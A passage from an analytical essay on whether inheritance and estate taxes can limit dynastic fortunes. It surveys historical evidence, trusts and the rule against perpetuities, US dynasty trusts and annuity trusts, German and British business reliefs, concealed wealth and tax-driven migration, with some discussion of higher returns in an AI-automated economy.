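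Waldenström's explanation also has a gap. If the middle class grows richer, the wealth shares of the top 0.1% and the rest of the top 1% should fall in the same proportion. But Kopczuk and Saez found that the American decline was concentrated among the very richest, with much smaller changes below the top 0.1%, and the Japanese estates show the same pattern. Something must have reduced the largest fortunes more than those just below them.

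Evidence from neutral countries partly supports each side. Moriguchi and Saez note that the Second World War affected top incomes much less in Sweden and Switzerland, as Piketty would expect. But Sweden's wealth became far more equal over the century without wartime destruction, which fits Waldenström's account better, although Sweden also had steep taxes.

If Waldenström is mostly right, the past is less reassuring for an automated economy. People paid for their homes and pensions out of wages. Without wages, wealth would no longer spread this way, and taxes or deliberate transfers of capital would have to spread it instead.

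### How estates respond to the tax

When a government raises the estate tax rate, taxable wealth shrinks. In *The Impact of the Estate Tax on the Wealth Accumulation and Avoidance Behavior of Donors*, Kopczuk and Slemrod (2001) compared the size of the largest American estates with the tax rates in force between 1916 and 1996. They estimated that the elasticity of reported estates with respect to the share left after tax was about 0.16, which implies that a 77% tax would make reported estates about 21% smaller than they would be without any tax.

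The tax rates people faced at age 45, or ten years before death, predicted the size of their estates better than the rate in the year they died. This makes sense if people plan their estates long in advance. It also means a sudden rate increase might look harmless at first but reduce revenue more later.

Reported estates can shrink because people save less, give more away or hide more, and the study could not separate these causes. The difference is crucial to whether the tax limits dynasties, because a family that spends the missing 21% really does have a smaller fortune, while one that puts it in a trust for the grandchildren has kept it from being taxed. The evidence is also limited because tax rates changed only a few times, often during a war or a depression that affected fortunes directly.

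### What heirs do with the money

Sweden has much better data on individual heirs. It had a wealth tax until 2007, so the authorities recorded what people owned. Researchers could link this data to inheritance records from the years before Sweden repealed its inheritance tax, and see how each heir's wealth changed after a parent died.

*Inheritance and Wealth Inequality* (Elinder, Erixson and Waldenström, 2018) found that inheritances made the distribution of wealth more equal, because poorer heirs gained more relative to what they already had. Swedish heirs also do not inherit debts, which helps the poorest. However, the gap in kronor between rich and poor heirs widened.

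Sweden's inheritance tax on its own slightly increased relative inequality, because it reduced the inheritances that were bringing poorer heirs closer to the rest. It could reduce inequality only if the government redistributed the revenue. A tax that exempted inheritances below several million dollars would not have this drawback, which arose because Sweden taxed fairly modest inheritances.

The equalizing effect does not seem to last. In *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* (2023), Nekoei and Seim followed Swedish heirs for longer and found that the typical heir used up the inheritance within a decade, while the richest heirs still had theirs. Inheritances therefore reduced inequality at first but increased it later. This is strong evidence for one part of Trammell and Patel's argument, that the rich hold on to wealth better than others.

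Both studies compare people within one generation. They cannot show whether a rich heir's grandchildren will also be rich, because the records cover only a few years. They also provide little evidence about the few hundred largest fortunes, which have little influence on results for the whole population.

### Rich families over five generations

The longest-running evidence on family wealth comes from surnames. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) collected the wealth at death of 18,869 people with rare surnames. People who share a very rare surname are probably related, so Clark and Cummins could compare the descendants of rich and poor families without tracing every birth. They grouped surnames by their holders' wealth in the mid-nineteenth century, then followed each group's average wealth.

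Families who were rich in Victorian times were still richer than average five generations later. The intergenerational elasticity of wealth was 0.70–0.75, so if one family was 1% richer than another, its children would be 0.70–0.75% richer on average. At the middle of that range, a family with 100 times the average wealth would have about 28 times the average after one generation and 2.5 times after five.

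The elasticity stayed about the same for 150 years, while the top rate of estate duty rose from 8% to 85% and the rate of the tax that replaced it later fell to 40%. If the duty had broken up family fortunes much faster, the elasticity should have dropped in the middle of the twentieth century. The tax may have made little difference because families passed on the abilities and connections that had made them rich, or they may have avoided much of it. Most of the families were not nearly rich enough to pay the top rates, so the few who were could have lost a lot without changing the average much.

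Even before death tax rates became steep, these families' wealth was moving back towards the average. This happens whenever the elasticity is below 1, though it can be slow. Family wealth would become permanently hereditary only if the elasticity rose to 1 or more, and no generation of English families in the study came close to that. But these families lived in an economy where others could build wealth from their wages.

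## Trusts, gifts and foundations that keep wealth out of the taxed estate

A tax at death applies to what the dead person owned. Lawyers have known for centuries how to arrange a rich family's fortune so that nobody in the family owns it. The tax may then not apply to the fortune for generations, however high the rate.

The usual way to keep wealth out of the taxed estate is a trust. Someone gives property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must manage it for other people, the beneficiaries. Suppose a grandmother puts $10 million into a trust that supports her daughter for life and then her grandson. The daughter receives $400,000 a year and lives in a house that belongs to the trust. When she dies, her estate contains, of this wealth, only what she saved from those payments. The trustee still owns the $10 million, so there is no transfer to tax unless the law has special rules for trusts.

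In return, the daughter gives up the right to sell the house, spend the $10 million or leave it to a friend. A founder who worries about spendthrift heirs may see these limits as another advantage.

### Entails and the rule against perpetuities

Landowners once got a similar result with an entail, or fee tail, which set the order in which descendants would inherit an estate and barred them from selling it. Most of the Western world abolished entails one to two centuries ago, according to Trammell and Patel.

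Long-lasting trusts could leave living heirs short of money. In the 1740s a Scottish landowner, John M'Culloch, tied up his estates and told trustees to control the rents for 60 years after he and his wife had died. Much of the money was to buy more land for later generations. His family complained that he had left his heir to starve for the sake of great-grandchildren. The court agreed and struck down the whole scheme in 1752, according to a Scottish Law Commission discussion paper on such trusts.

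English judges developed the rule against perpetuities, which goes back to a case of 1682. It required that the people entitled to a trust's property be known for certain no later than 21 years after the death of somebody alive when the trust began. A trust that used a newborn baby as its measuring life could leave the question open for 106 years if the baby lived to 85. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, says the rule serves to keep property marketable and to limit control by the dead, who can't foresee how circumstances will change. Although the rule had nothing to do with tax, it meant that trusts came to an end, and once a living person owned the property again, a tax at death could reach it.

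### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a merchant banker from a Swiss banking family who died in England in 1797, used his will to test how much a fortune could grow within these limits. He had already set up his three sons in business, and he left his widow and children fairly modest sums. The rest, about £600,000, went to trustees, who were to invest all the income in land until every son and grandson alive or conceived at his death had died. The trustees would then divide the land between the eldest male-line descendants of the three sons, and nobody alive when Thellusson died could receive any of it.

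There were nine measuring lives, including twins still in the womb. A calculation in the court report showed that the fund would exceed £19 million if the last of the nine lived another 70 years and the money earned 5%. Other forecasts went as high as £38.4 million. By comparison, a large Bank of England loan to the government in 1790 was £500,000.

The family sued and lost, because Thellusson had kept within the rule. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal" but upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords upheld it again in 1805. Between the two rulings, Loughborough took a bill to Parliament to prevent more wills like it. He said several lawyers already had instructions to draft them. Another supporter, Lord Hawkesbury, warned that so much property in one person's hands would endanger the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3.

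The Accumulations Act 1800 limited how long a trust could add its income to its capital, but not how long the trust itself could last. Accumulation could continue, for example, for 21 years after the giver's death or until a child came of age. After that, the trustees had to pay the income to somebody. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, so his trust became a test of accumulation without these limits.

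Thellusson's trust failed. When his last grandson died in 1856, the estate came to little more than £500,000. It had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, a yield of 3.3%, and if the trustees had reinvested everything at that rate, they would have had about £4 million by 1856. Later writers have blamed the lawyers. The lawsuits went on for about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost around £150,000, but even if the trustees had paid all of that at the start, it would account for at most £1 million of the shortfall. Poor management probably did more damage. In 1831, after more than 30 years, the estate's income was still only about £22,000.

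Sitkoff concludes that the alarm was misplaced, and also cites Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to accumulate for up to 200 years. In 1990, Boston's fund held less than $5 million and Philadelphia's less than half that. On this view, a trust can become disproportionately rich only if its investments outperform everyone else's, and trustees have no special ability to achieve that.

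That overlooks saving. A trust that reinvests all its income outgrows owners who spend some of theirs, even at the same return. If the average owner saves 70%, the trust grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster than their wealth at a 5% return, and fees, bad management and lawsuits can easily use up that advantage. At a 50% return the gap is 15 points, and the trust's share of all wealth grows about 90-fold in 30 years. Careless management would be much less likely to use up an advantage that large, and an AI trustee might manage the trust more carefully.

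### Giving early

In the United States, each person can give away during life or leave at death a combined $15 million free of tax in 2026, up from $13.99 million in 2025, according to the IRS page *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*. A married couple can pass on $30 million. The top tax rate above the exemption is 40%. The new exemption is permanent under the law and rises with inflation, according to Morgan Lewis' *IRS Announces Increased Gift and Estate Tax Exemption Amounts for 2026* (2025), though a later Congress could still lower it.

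In 2026 anyone can give up to $19,000 each to any number of people without using any of their exemption. A couple whose children, in-laws and grandchildren total 12 can give them $456,000 a year. If the couple does this every year and the gifts are invested at 5%, they come to about $30 million after 30 years, as much as the couple's combined exemption.

For a founder, the timing of a gift matters more than its size, because the tax depends on what the property is worth on the day of the gift. Suppose a founder gives her children shares worth $15 million and the company then becomes 100 times as valuable. The children now hold $1.5 billion, but the gift used only $15 million of her exemption. If she had kept the shares until she died, the estate tax on them would have been $594 million.

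### Trusts that never end

A gift to a child keeps the money out of the parent's estate, but any of it the child still has at death is part of the child's estate. A trust for children, grandchildren and later descendants avoids this. Congress responded with a generation-skipping tax, which charges the top estate tax rate when property passes to grandchildren or later descendants without an estate tax in between.

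But this tax has its own exemption, also $15 million per donor in 2026. A donor can use it to cover a gift to a trust, and later descendants can then benefit without any further transfer tax, according to *Legacy Planning Once Removed*, a podcast from the law firm McGuireWoods. The exemption also covers any growth in the gift for as long as the trust lasts.

State law determined how long a trust could last, and most states had inherited the English rule against perpetuities, which limited it. After Congress enacted the current version of the generation-skipping tax in 1986, local bankers and lawyers lobbied their states to drop the rule, and 20 had done so for trusts by the time Sitkoff wrote. Some allowed trusts to last 360 or 1,000 years, which is effectively no limit. Donors could use these laws without moving, by appointing a trustee in South Dakota or Delaware and sending the money there.

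Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach measured the effect using banks' reports to federal regulators. States that abolished the rule gained an average of $6 billion each in trust assets, or about 20%. The gains came only in states that didn't tax the income of out-of-state donors' trusts, which is good evidence that the donors, or their advisers, wanted the tax savings.

Suppose a trust starts with $15 million, grows by 5% a year and lasts 90 years, during which three generations of heirs die. It ends with about $1.2 billion. If each heir had owned the money outright and paid 40% at death, the family would have about $260 million. The heirs' own exemptions would narrow this gap, but without them the trust ends with 4.6 times as much, whatever the return. American trusts, however, pay higher income tax than most individuals on the income they keep. That matters little if the heirs would pay the top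 rate anyway, or if the trust holds shares that pay no dividends.

The exemption limits how much can go into such a trust, and $30 million is at most 3 percent of a billionaire's fortune. The very rich have therefore looked for ways to move far larger sums without using the exemption.

### Giving away only the growth

A grantor retained annuity trust pays the owner back what he put in, plus a modest rate of interest, and leaves anything above that to his heirs. The government sets this rate, often called the hurdle, each month from the interest rates on its own debt.

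Take an owner who puts $100 million of shares into a two-year trust when the hurdle is 5%. The trust has to make two equal payments that are together worth $100 million today, after discounting each by 5% a year:

payment ÷ 1.05 + payment ÷ 1.05² = $100 million

Each payment is therefore about $53.8 million. For tax purposes, the owner has given away $100 million and kept the right to payments worth $100 million, so the gift is worth nothing and no gift tax is due. According to *Avoiding $8 Billion in Taxes*, by the trust company Greenleaf Trust, this "zeroed-out" version became possible when the Tax Court ruled in favor of a Walmart heir in 2000.

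If the shares rise 50% a year, they are worth $150 million after one year, and the trust returns $53.8 million of them. The remaining $96.2 million grows to $144.3 million, the trust makes its second payment, and about $90.5 million is left for the heirs. Gift tax on that amount would have been $36 million. If the shares rise by exactly 5% a year, the two payments leave nothing for the heirs.

The owner can also put the returned shares into a new trust and repeat the process. The last column below shows how much of the holding belongs to the heirs after five two-year rounds, if the hurdle stays at 5%.

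| Growth of the shares per year | Left for heirs after two years | Heirs' part of the shares after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | nothing | none |
| 10% | $8 million | 29% |
| 20% | $26 million | 63% |
| 50% | $90.5 million | 92% |
| 100% | $239 million | 99% |

An owner whose shares rise 50% a year can pass on almost all of them within a decade without paying gift tax or using any exemption.

If the shares fall, the trust gives back whatever it has and the family loses only the legal fees. Owners can improve their chances by putting each holding in its own trust. If one $50 million holding rises 50% a year and another falls 20% a year, two separate trusts would leave the heirs about $45 million. A single trust holding both would leave them about $23 million, because the losses would offset some of the gains. The main risk is that the owner dies before the two years are up, in which case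 most or all of the shares count as part of the estate.

Annuity trusts suit the kind of growth AI companies have had. NDTV's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, One of the World's Richest Men*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the head of the leading AI chipmaker and his wife, Lori, set up several of these trusts in 2016. The shares in them were later worth over $15 billion. Other Nvidia executives have used them too. A securities filing on the site PortfolioSavvy (2025) lists about 2.9 million shares in three annuity trusts of Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress. The shares were worth more than $500 million in December 2025, though the filing doesn't show how much of that will go to her heirs.

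Huang had used a different device in 2012, when he put $7 million of Nvidia shares into an intentionally defective grantor trust, which planners call an "I Dig It". By 2023 the holding was worth over $3 billion. This kind of trust is separate from its founder for estate tax but not for income tax, so the founder pays the tax on what the trust earns. If the founder pays $4 million of tax on $10 million of trust income, the heirs are $4 million better off, and the payment doesn't count as another gift. Owners can also sell shares to the trust on credit at low interest, which leaves the growth to the heirs. For a family that wants to skip several generations, this works better than an annuity trust, whose owner generally can't apply the generation-skipping exemption until the payments end. By then the shares may be far too valuable for the exemption to cover.

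NDTV reports that the Huangs' planning would save about $8 billion in tax. But nobody knew in 2012 or 2016 how much Nvidia would be worth, and many founders must have set up similar trusts for shares that never gained much value. The system lets any founder try this and doesn't tax those whose shares rise.

The table probably can't be extended to full automation, when every owner might earn 50% a year. Lenders would hardly accept 5% if they could earn 50% by owning robots, so interest rates would rise, and the hurdle would rise with them. An annuity trust depends on shares that outgrow the interest rate, so it may work best during the transition, when a few companies grow very fast while interest rates are still low. The fortunes that Trammell and Patel worry about would form in the same period.

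### Capital gains that disappear at death

American heirs get another tax break. If a man buys shares for $1 million and sells them for $100 million, he owes capital gains tax on $99 million. If he dies before selling, his heirs can treat the shares as though they had bought them for $100 million, and nobody ever pays income tax on the gain. The family loses this reset if he gives the shares away while he is alive, according to the law firm Farrell Fritz's note *IRS Hands “Trump Account” Donors a Gift Tax Break*. The recipient instead takes over his original $1 million cost.

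Whether a family does better by keeping shares until death or giving them away early depends on how rich it is. A couple with $30 million usually does better by keeping them, because their heirs will then owe neither estate tax nor capital gains tax. Someone with billions usually does better by giving. Suppose a woman has used up her exemption and owns $100 million of shares that she bought for almost nothing. If she keeps them until she dies, her heirs get $60 million after estate tax. If she passes them on early through an annuity trust and the capital gains rate is 20%, her heirs keep $80 million when they sell. They keep the full $100 million if the shares are never sold, which is possible because a trust with no end date may never have to sell them.

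### Foundations

The American estate tax exempts money left to charity. An owner with $100 million above the exemption can leave the children $60 million after tax, or put the whole $100 million into a private foundation and make the children its directors. An owner who gives shares to the foundation while alive also gets an income tax deduction. NDTV reports that the Huangs have reduced their taxes partly by donating large amounts of Nvidia shares to their foundation.

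Family members who direct a foundation can't legally spend its money on themselves beyond reasonable pay for their work. But they decide which universities, hospitals, museums and policy institutes receive it, and they can choose their own successors. Some foundations also control large companies. A foundation may be a good substitute for an inheritance tax if the purpose of the tax is to give poorer people more to live on, but it does much less to limit the influence of rich families.

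Whether the required 5% annual payout keeps a foundation from growing relative to everyone else depends on the return:

- At a 10% return, the foundation pays out half its income and saves the other half. If the average owner saves 70%, the foundation's share of total wealth shrinks by 2% a year and falls by 45% in 30 years.
- At a 50% return, it pays out only a tenth and saves 90%, just like the thrifty family in the earlier example. Its share grows 20-fold in 30 years.

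The two effects balance at a return of about 17%. At a 50% return, the minimum payout would have to be 15% of assets to stop the foundation from outgrowing the economy. Even the present 5% minimum is loose, since running costs, including salaries, can count towards it, and Trammell and Patel write that foundations can largely circumvent it. Waiting might benefit the causes a foundation supports, because the foundation would have far more to give later, but the founder's descendants would still choose those causes.

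### How much wealth is in these structures

Estimates of how much wealth perpetual trusts hold are poor. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff calculated that by 2003 roughly $100 billion had moved to states that allowed them, about a tenth of the trust assets that banks and other institutions reported. They couldn't tell how much of that money was in perpetual or tax-exempt trusts, and their figure leaves out trusts managed by family members, who don't file these reports.

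More recently, Daniel Hemel, a tax law professor quoted by NDTV, estimates that about $200 billion a year escapes the estate tax through trusts and other planning. At a 40% rate, the lost tax would be $80 billion a year. The $200 billion would be around 7% of the $2.9 trillion or so that Americans pass on at death each year, by the rough calculation in the first section. It must be a much larger share of what the very rich pass on, since the exemption already frees all but the richest families from the tax.

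Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, projected that the dynasty trusts of ultra-rich families could hold $21 trillion by 2045 and save them $8.4 trillion in tax. The tax saving is 40% of the projected holdings, which would be right only if the families would otherwise have paid the full rate on every dollar and left nothing to charity. That is unlikely. The $21 trillion should also be treated with caution, because it is a forecast based partly on the wealth industry's estimates.

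ProPublica, an American newsroom, obtained confidential tax records and found evidence in them that at least half of the 100 richest Americans had used trusts that avoid estate tax. *The Great Inheritors*, an article from the same investigation, traces how the Scripps, Mellon and Mars families kept their fortunes for a century. Andrew Mellon, a banker who became Treasury secretary, had argued that keeping a single fortune together for generations "has been proven to be impossible". Forbes put the three families' combined wealth at $114 billion, ProPublica reports. The article covers these families because their money lasted, so they are weak evidence of how often fortunes last.

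Some of this wealth is abroad. Leaked files from the offshore law firm Appleby contained information on more than 2,600 trusts, about two thirds of them in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. That count doesn't measure how much wealth the trusts hold.

Trusts also cast some doubt on the evidence from the Forbes 400 that great fortunes fade, because the Forbes 400 lists individuals. A fortune held by several trusts for dozens of cousins may be intact even if none of them appears on the list. Estate tax records have the same problem, since they show only what people owned when they died.

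### Taxing trusts when nobody has died

A government can tax a trust or family foundation at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a death. Germany taxes family foundations every 30 years as if their assets had passed to two children, at a top rate of 30%. Britain charges most trusts up to 6% of their value above an exempt amount every ten years, and usually 20% when someone puts property into one during their lifetime.

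The table uses the growth-gap formula to compare these charges with a tax at death, again assuming saving rates of 90% for the fortune and 70% for the average owner. It leaves out exemptions and Britain's entry charge.

| Charge | Growth gap it would cancel, per year | Highest return at which it would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: 6% every 10 years | 0.6% | 3% |
| Germany: 30% every 30 years | 1.2% | 6% |
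| 40% at death, every 30 years | 1.7% | 8.5% |

Both charges are lighter than a 40% tax at death, and reliefs for business assets can make them lighter still. Three of Britain's ten-yearly charges add up to about 17%. With the entry charge, a trust pays about 34% over its first 30 years, not far below 40%. After that, it pays much less than an heir who owns the money outright. Germany's charge might be just enough to hold a family foundation in check at ordinary returns. At a 50% return, neither charge would be nearly enough, and the rate would have to be 63% every ten years or 95% every 30.

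The timetable is still a good idea because longer lives would not delay the charge. Shorter intervals between charges are better when returns are high, because a fortune untaxed for 30 years could give the people who control it enough power to get the tax repealed before it falls due.

Limits on how long trusts can last are a much weaker tool, and most governments that have reviewed them have loosened or dropped them. Manitoba abolished its limits in 1983, and Jersey, Guernsey and Ireland followed between 2006 and 2009. In 2009, England replaced its complicated rule with a flat 125-year limit and, for most new trusts, ended the restrictions on accumulating income that dated from an 1800 Act. A 40% tax charged only when a 125-year trust ended would offset only 0.4 percentage points a year of extra growth. Congress could do more by ending a trust's exemption from the generation-skipping tax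 after a few decades, however long state law lets the trust last.

The Scottish Law Commission proposed to abolish Scotland's limits too and let a court rewrite a trust's purposes after 25 years if circumstances had changed. The Commission thought Parliament's worry in 1800 about the power of vast estates was no longer a valid reason to restrict trusts. It pointed out that South Africa had never had such rules and did not seem to have suffered. That view was reasonable for trusts that struggled to keep up with inflation, but it would be much harder to defend if returns rose several-fold.

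Eric Kades, an American law professor, instead proposes a minimum spending rule for trusts, backed by a special income tax on dynasty trusts that save too much, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. Kades is mainly concerned that such trusts hold back consumption, but the rule could also expose more wealth to the estate tax, because money that leaves an exempt trust loses its exemption. An heir who saved that money would owe estate tax on it at death like anyone else. The minimum would have to rise with returns, or it would become as easy to meet as the 5% rule for foundations.

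The simplest American reforms would close particular loopholes. Proposals during the Biden administration would have taxed sales to "I Dig It" trusts and counted the founder's income tax payments as gifts. Congress enacted none of them, according to Greenleaf Trust.

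## Business reliefs, hidden wealth and moving abroad

A trust leaves a fortune with no owner to tax, but a fortune that clearly has an owner can also go untaxed. The law may exempt or undervalue the assets, the family may hide them, or the owner may move somewhere without an inheritance tax.

### Germany's relief for companies

Germany taxes a child's inheritance at up to 30%, after an allowance of €400,000. Sachverständigenrat (2025), the annual report of the economists who advise the German government, describes the much better terms that family companies get. When someone receives business assets worth up to €26 million, 85% of the value is exempt if they keep the company for five years and its payroll over those years adds up to at least four times its earlier yearly average. The whole amount can be exempt if they accept stricter conditions for seven years.

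Above €26 million the exemption shrinks, and at €90 million it disappears. But the recipient can ask for a needs test instead. They then pay the tax with at most half of their "available" wealth, and the tax office waives the rest. Available wealth excludes the company, any other business assets the recipient owns, and everything the giver keeps. A child who owns nothing else therefore counts as needy, however large the company is.

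The table applies these rules to one child, assuming the company holds no passive investments.

| What the child receives | Child's other wealth | Tax | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million in the bank | none | €494,000 | 16.5% |
| €3 million of company shares | none | €3,500 | 0.1% |
| €30 million in the bank | none | €8.9 million | 29.6% |
| €1 billion of company shares | €20 million of listed shares | €10 million | 1% |
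| €1 billion of company shares | none | nothing | 0% |

The tax office can reopen a waiver if the child receives other wealth within ten years. But families can prepare by turning the child's private wealth into business assets before the transfer.

Tax records show the same pattern. From 2020 to 2024, the average tax rate on transfers above €20 million was 14.3% before waivers and 7.3% after them, according to the Sachverständigenrat. Among transfers above €2.5 million, larger ones were taxed at lower average rates. Official figures given to the German parliament (Bundestag, 2026) list 45 waivers in 2024. The recipients got €11.1 billion and owed €3.65 billion in tax before the waivers, but had to pay €0.28 billion, or 2.5% of what they received.

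The next year was similar. In 2025, 34 people received about €12 billion and paid around 2%, according to SoVD's *Erneut Milliarden-Steuergeschenke für Großerben* (2026), a statement by unions and charities that want to end the relief. Jirmann (2026) writes in *Karlsruhe prüft das Großerbenprivileg* that people who received smaller sums that still exceeded their allowances paid about five times the rate charged on billion-euro transfers. By the growth-gap formula, a 2% tax once every 30 years offsets less than 0.1 percentage points of extra annual growth.

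An inheritance tax exemption for companies goes largely to the rich. The economist Tobias Hentze told the Berliner Steuergespräche, a forum on tax policy, that business assets make up about two thirds of the wealth of Germany's top 1%.

### The Constitutional Court's rulings

The present relief grew out of attempts to satisfy Germany's Constitutional Court. In 2006 the court objected that the tax undervalued land and companies compared with money in the bank. Parliament introduced more realistic valuations but also exempted most business wealth from 2009 onward, and effective rates on large fortunes fell sharply.

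In December 2014 the court rejected that version too, finding the relief incompatible with the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2014). The judges accepted an 85% exemption in principle (Rath, 2026, *Erbschaftsteuer vor Gericht*), but they objected that the heirs of large companies got it automatically. They wanted the state to check whether those heirs could pay the tax without harming the business.

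Parliament responded in 2016 with the needs test. It was supposed to deny relief to people who could afford the tax, but it counts only what the recipient owns outside the business, and families learned to take advantage of that limit. The tax waived under the test rose from about €450 million in 2021 to €3.4 billion in 2024.

A third challenge, case 1 BvR 804/22, concerns whether the state may still spare people who inherit companies while other heirs pay. The court heard it on 13 October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Rath concluded from the hearing that less would probably change than many people expect. According to the accounting firm PwC, the court also has before it a separate complaint that the tax's allowances and rates are unconstitutional because parliament has not adjusted them for inflation.

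### Britain's limits on farm and business relief

Until April 2026, Britain exempted qualifying farms and unlisted family companies from inheritance tax without limit. In 2021–22, 4% of the estates claiming business relief received more than half of it, according to government figures.

The government announced in October 2024 that it would limit full relief to £1 million per person. After long protests by farmers, it raised the limit to £2.5 million in December 2025. A widow or widower can use their spouse's unused limit, so a couple can pass on up to £5 million with full relief. Above the limit, half the value is exempt, which makes the effective tax rate 20% instead of the usual 40%. Heirs can pay the tax in ten yearly installments without interest.

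If a widow leaves a £10 million farm and both spouses' limits are available, her heirs owe 20% of £5 million, ignoring the ordinary exemptions. That is £1 million, or £100,000 a year for ten years. The heirs to a £1 billion company would owe just under £200 million. Unlike the German needs test, the British rule charges the larger business a higher effective rate.

A 20% rate would cancel a growth gap of only about 0.7% a year. The tax is also easy to avoid with some planning. If an owner gives shares to a child and lives another seven years, no inheritance tax is due on them, whatever they are worth.

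### Does the tax ruin healthy firms?

Supporters of business relief worry that heirs may own a valuable company but have little cash. If they have to pay the tax with money from the business, it may invest less or lay people off, and some heirs may have to sell. vbw's *Erbschaftsteuer* (2025), a position paper from Bavarian employers, warns that many medium-sized and large family firms might not survive without the relief. DIHK's *Erbschaftsteuer* (2026), from Germany's chambers of commerce, likewise calls the relief a basis for growth and jobs.

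The British farm shows how this could happen. Farmland earns little compared with its price. If the farm earns 1% of its value a year, the installments take its entire income for a decade.

Greece provides some of the best evidence that the tax can hurt companies. Margarita Tsoutsoura's *The Effect of Succession Taxes on Family Firm Investment* (2015) studied a 2002 reform that cut the tax on passing a firm to relatives from 20% to less than 2.4%. Under the old tax, investment fell by more than 40% around family successions, and the firms used up their cash reserves. This harm is serious, though a few years of lower investment is much less severe than closure.

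In Germany, according to Jirmann, the judges who ruled in 2014 found no empirical proof that the tax had endangered companies or jobs, but they still gave parliament a lot of discretion. More than 95% of the tax waived in 2024 was on gifts, which weakens the argument that there is no cash to pay the tax, because the owner had usually chosen the date and could have set money aside. Poelchau (2026), in *Erbschaftsteuer*, reports on a study by the IMK, a union-linked research institute, which argues that the relief can be bad for a company as well as unfair.

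Heirs who lack the cash to pay tax on a company need more time, but not necessarily a lower tax. *Tax inheritances more evenly and strengthen private wealth accumulation* (2025), by the German economic advisers, recommends much less relief, abolishing or at least tightly limiting the needs test, and generous deferral. Suppose the tax on a €100 million company is €30 million. If the company earns 5% a year, the tax equals six years of profit, or 30% of profit for 20 years (before interest). If it earns 50%, the tax equals about seven months of profit. If automation raised returns, the cash problem would therefore shrink for most companies, but it would remain for young ones whose value lies in future profits.

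The argument about jobs would weaken even faster. Germany's payroll condition compares a company's payroll with its own past payroll, so an AI company with hardly any staff could get the full exemption while protecting hardly any jobs. A manufacturer that replaced its workers with robots soon after the transfer might lose the exemption, but a family could avoid that by automating several years before the transfer.

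### What is an unlisted AI company worth?

To tax shares, tax offices also have to value them. Listed shares have a market price every trading day. For unlisted companies, German tax offices start from sales of shares between unrelated people in the past year, if there were any. Otherwise they can multiply the company's average annual profit over the last three years by 13.75, so a company that earns €10 million a year would be valued at €137.5 million.

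This formula is of little use for a young AI company that has made losses for three years while developing a model. Its buildings and computers have a value, but investors may be paying for technology that could be worth a hundred times as much, or nothing. Outside investors already struggle to value such technology, and Trammell and Patel add that publishing the details may destroy some of their value. The tax office would have the same difficulty as other outsiders, and the owner has good reason to understate the company's prospects.

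Share sales to investors help in valuing a private company, but the price can be misleading. Venture investors often buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders do. The founders' ordinary shares are worth less, and how much less is a matter of opinion. A family that finances its company from profits may have no recent share sale to use as a guide.

Families can also lower the taxable value by splitting a company up. Suppose a founder leaves a quarter of a $1 billion company to each of four children, and an appraiser takes 30% off each stake because it gives no control and would be hard to sell. The family pays tax on $700 million, so a 40% tax takes only 28% of the company's full value, yet the four children together still control the company. German law allows a similar discount of up to 30% if the company's articles restrict payouts and the sale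 of shares.

Paying the tax in shares would avoid much of the valuation problem, because a 40% tax would take 40% of the shares whatever the company is worth.

### Wealth the tax office never sees

Wealth that the authorities don't know about is harder still to tax. Neil Cummins (2022), in *The Hidden Wealth of English Dynasties, 1892–2016*, estimated it from records of what people left when they died. Cummins again tracked rich families by surname, and compared the wealth that later generations declared with the amount expected from their ancestors' wealth. The shortfall is the estimate of hidden wealth, in whatever form the family held it.

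Using this method, Cummins estimates that English elites concealed 20–32% of their wealth between 1920 and 1992. The estimate is indirect and could partly reflect wrong assumptions about how fast fortunes normally fade, so he checked it against other evidence. Among families with the same declared wealth, those with more estimated hidden wealth were more likely to appear in leaked offshore records from 2013–16. They also had more expensive houses and sent more children to Oxford and Cambridge.

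When hidden wealth is included, the share owned by England's richest 10% fell by about a third less over the past century than official figures show. So estate duty and the other forces that shrank great fortunes were less effective than they appeared. Some of this wealth was probably hidden legally, in trusts or through gifts to children.

Concealment on this scale greatly weakens a steep tax. If a family hides 20–32% of its fortune, an 80% tax collects only 54–64% of the total. Over 30 years, the tax can then cancel a growth gap of only 2.6% to 3.4% a year, compared with 5.4% if nothing is hidden. If the family's share had grown 20-fold, as it would at a 50% return, the hidden part alone would leave the heirs with four to six times their parents' starting share, even if the state took everything it could find.

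Secret bank accounts are probably harder to keep now than during most of the period Cummins studied. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on all their payments from the United States if they failed to report American customers. Trammell and Patel credit it with getting Switzerland to give up its bank secrecy. More than a hundred countries have since agreed to exchange information about accounts automatically. These agreements mostly cover financial accounts, so a family can still hide money in art or in property owned through a shell company. A family could also hide its ownership of a data center without much difficulty, even if the data center uses as much electricity as a city and is itself very hard to hide.

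### Do the very rich move?

Some owners move to avoid tax instead of hiding their wealth. The best evidence from the United States comes from *Taxing Billionaires* (Moretti and Wilson, 2023), which tracked where the Forbes 400 lived between 1981 and 2017. Some states had their own estate taxes throughout this period, but until 2001 a federal credit offset them for rich estates, so living in such a state cost a billionaire nothing extra. Congress then phased out the credit, and the state taxes, typically with a top rate of 16%, became an added expense.

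Billionaires responded strongly to state estate taxes. The number living in states with an estate tax fell by 35% relative to other states. Of those who lived in a taxing state in 2001, 21% had moved to one without the tax by 2010, while only about 1% moved the other way. Older billionaires were more sensitive to the tax, as one would expect if they were moving to avoid it.

*Alleged Tax Competition*, by Marius Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet (2014), found much less movement in Switzerland, where the cantons set their own inheritance taxes. Most cantons abolished the tax on bequests to children, often because politicians feared that rich old people would leave. But 36 years of data gave little sign that rich pensioners moved in response to the tax.

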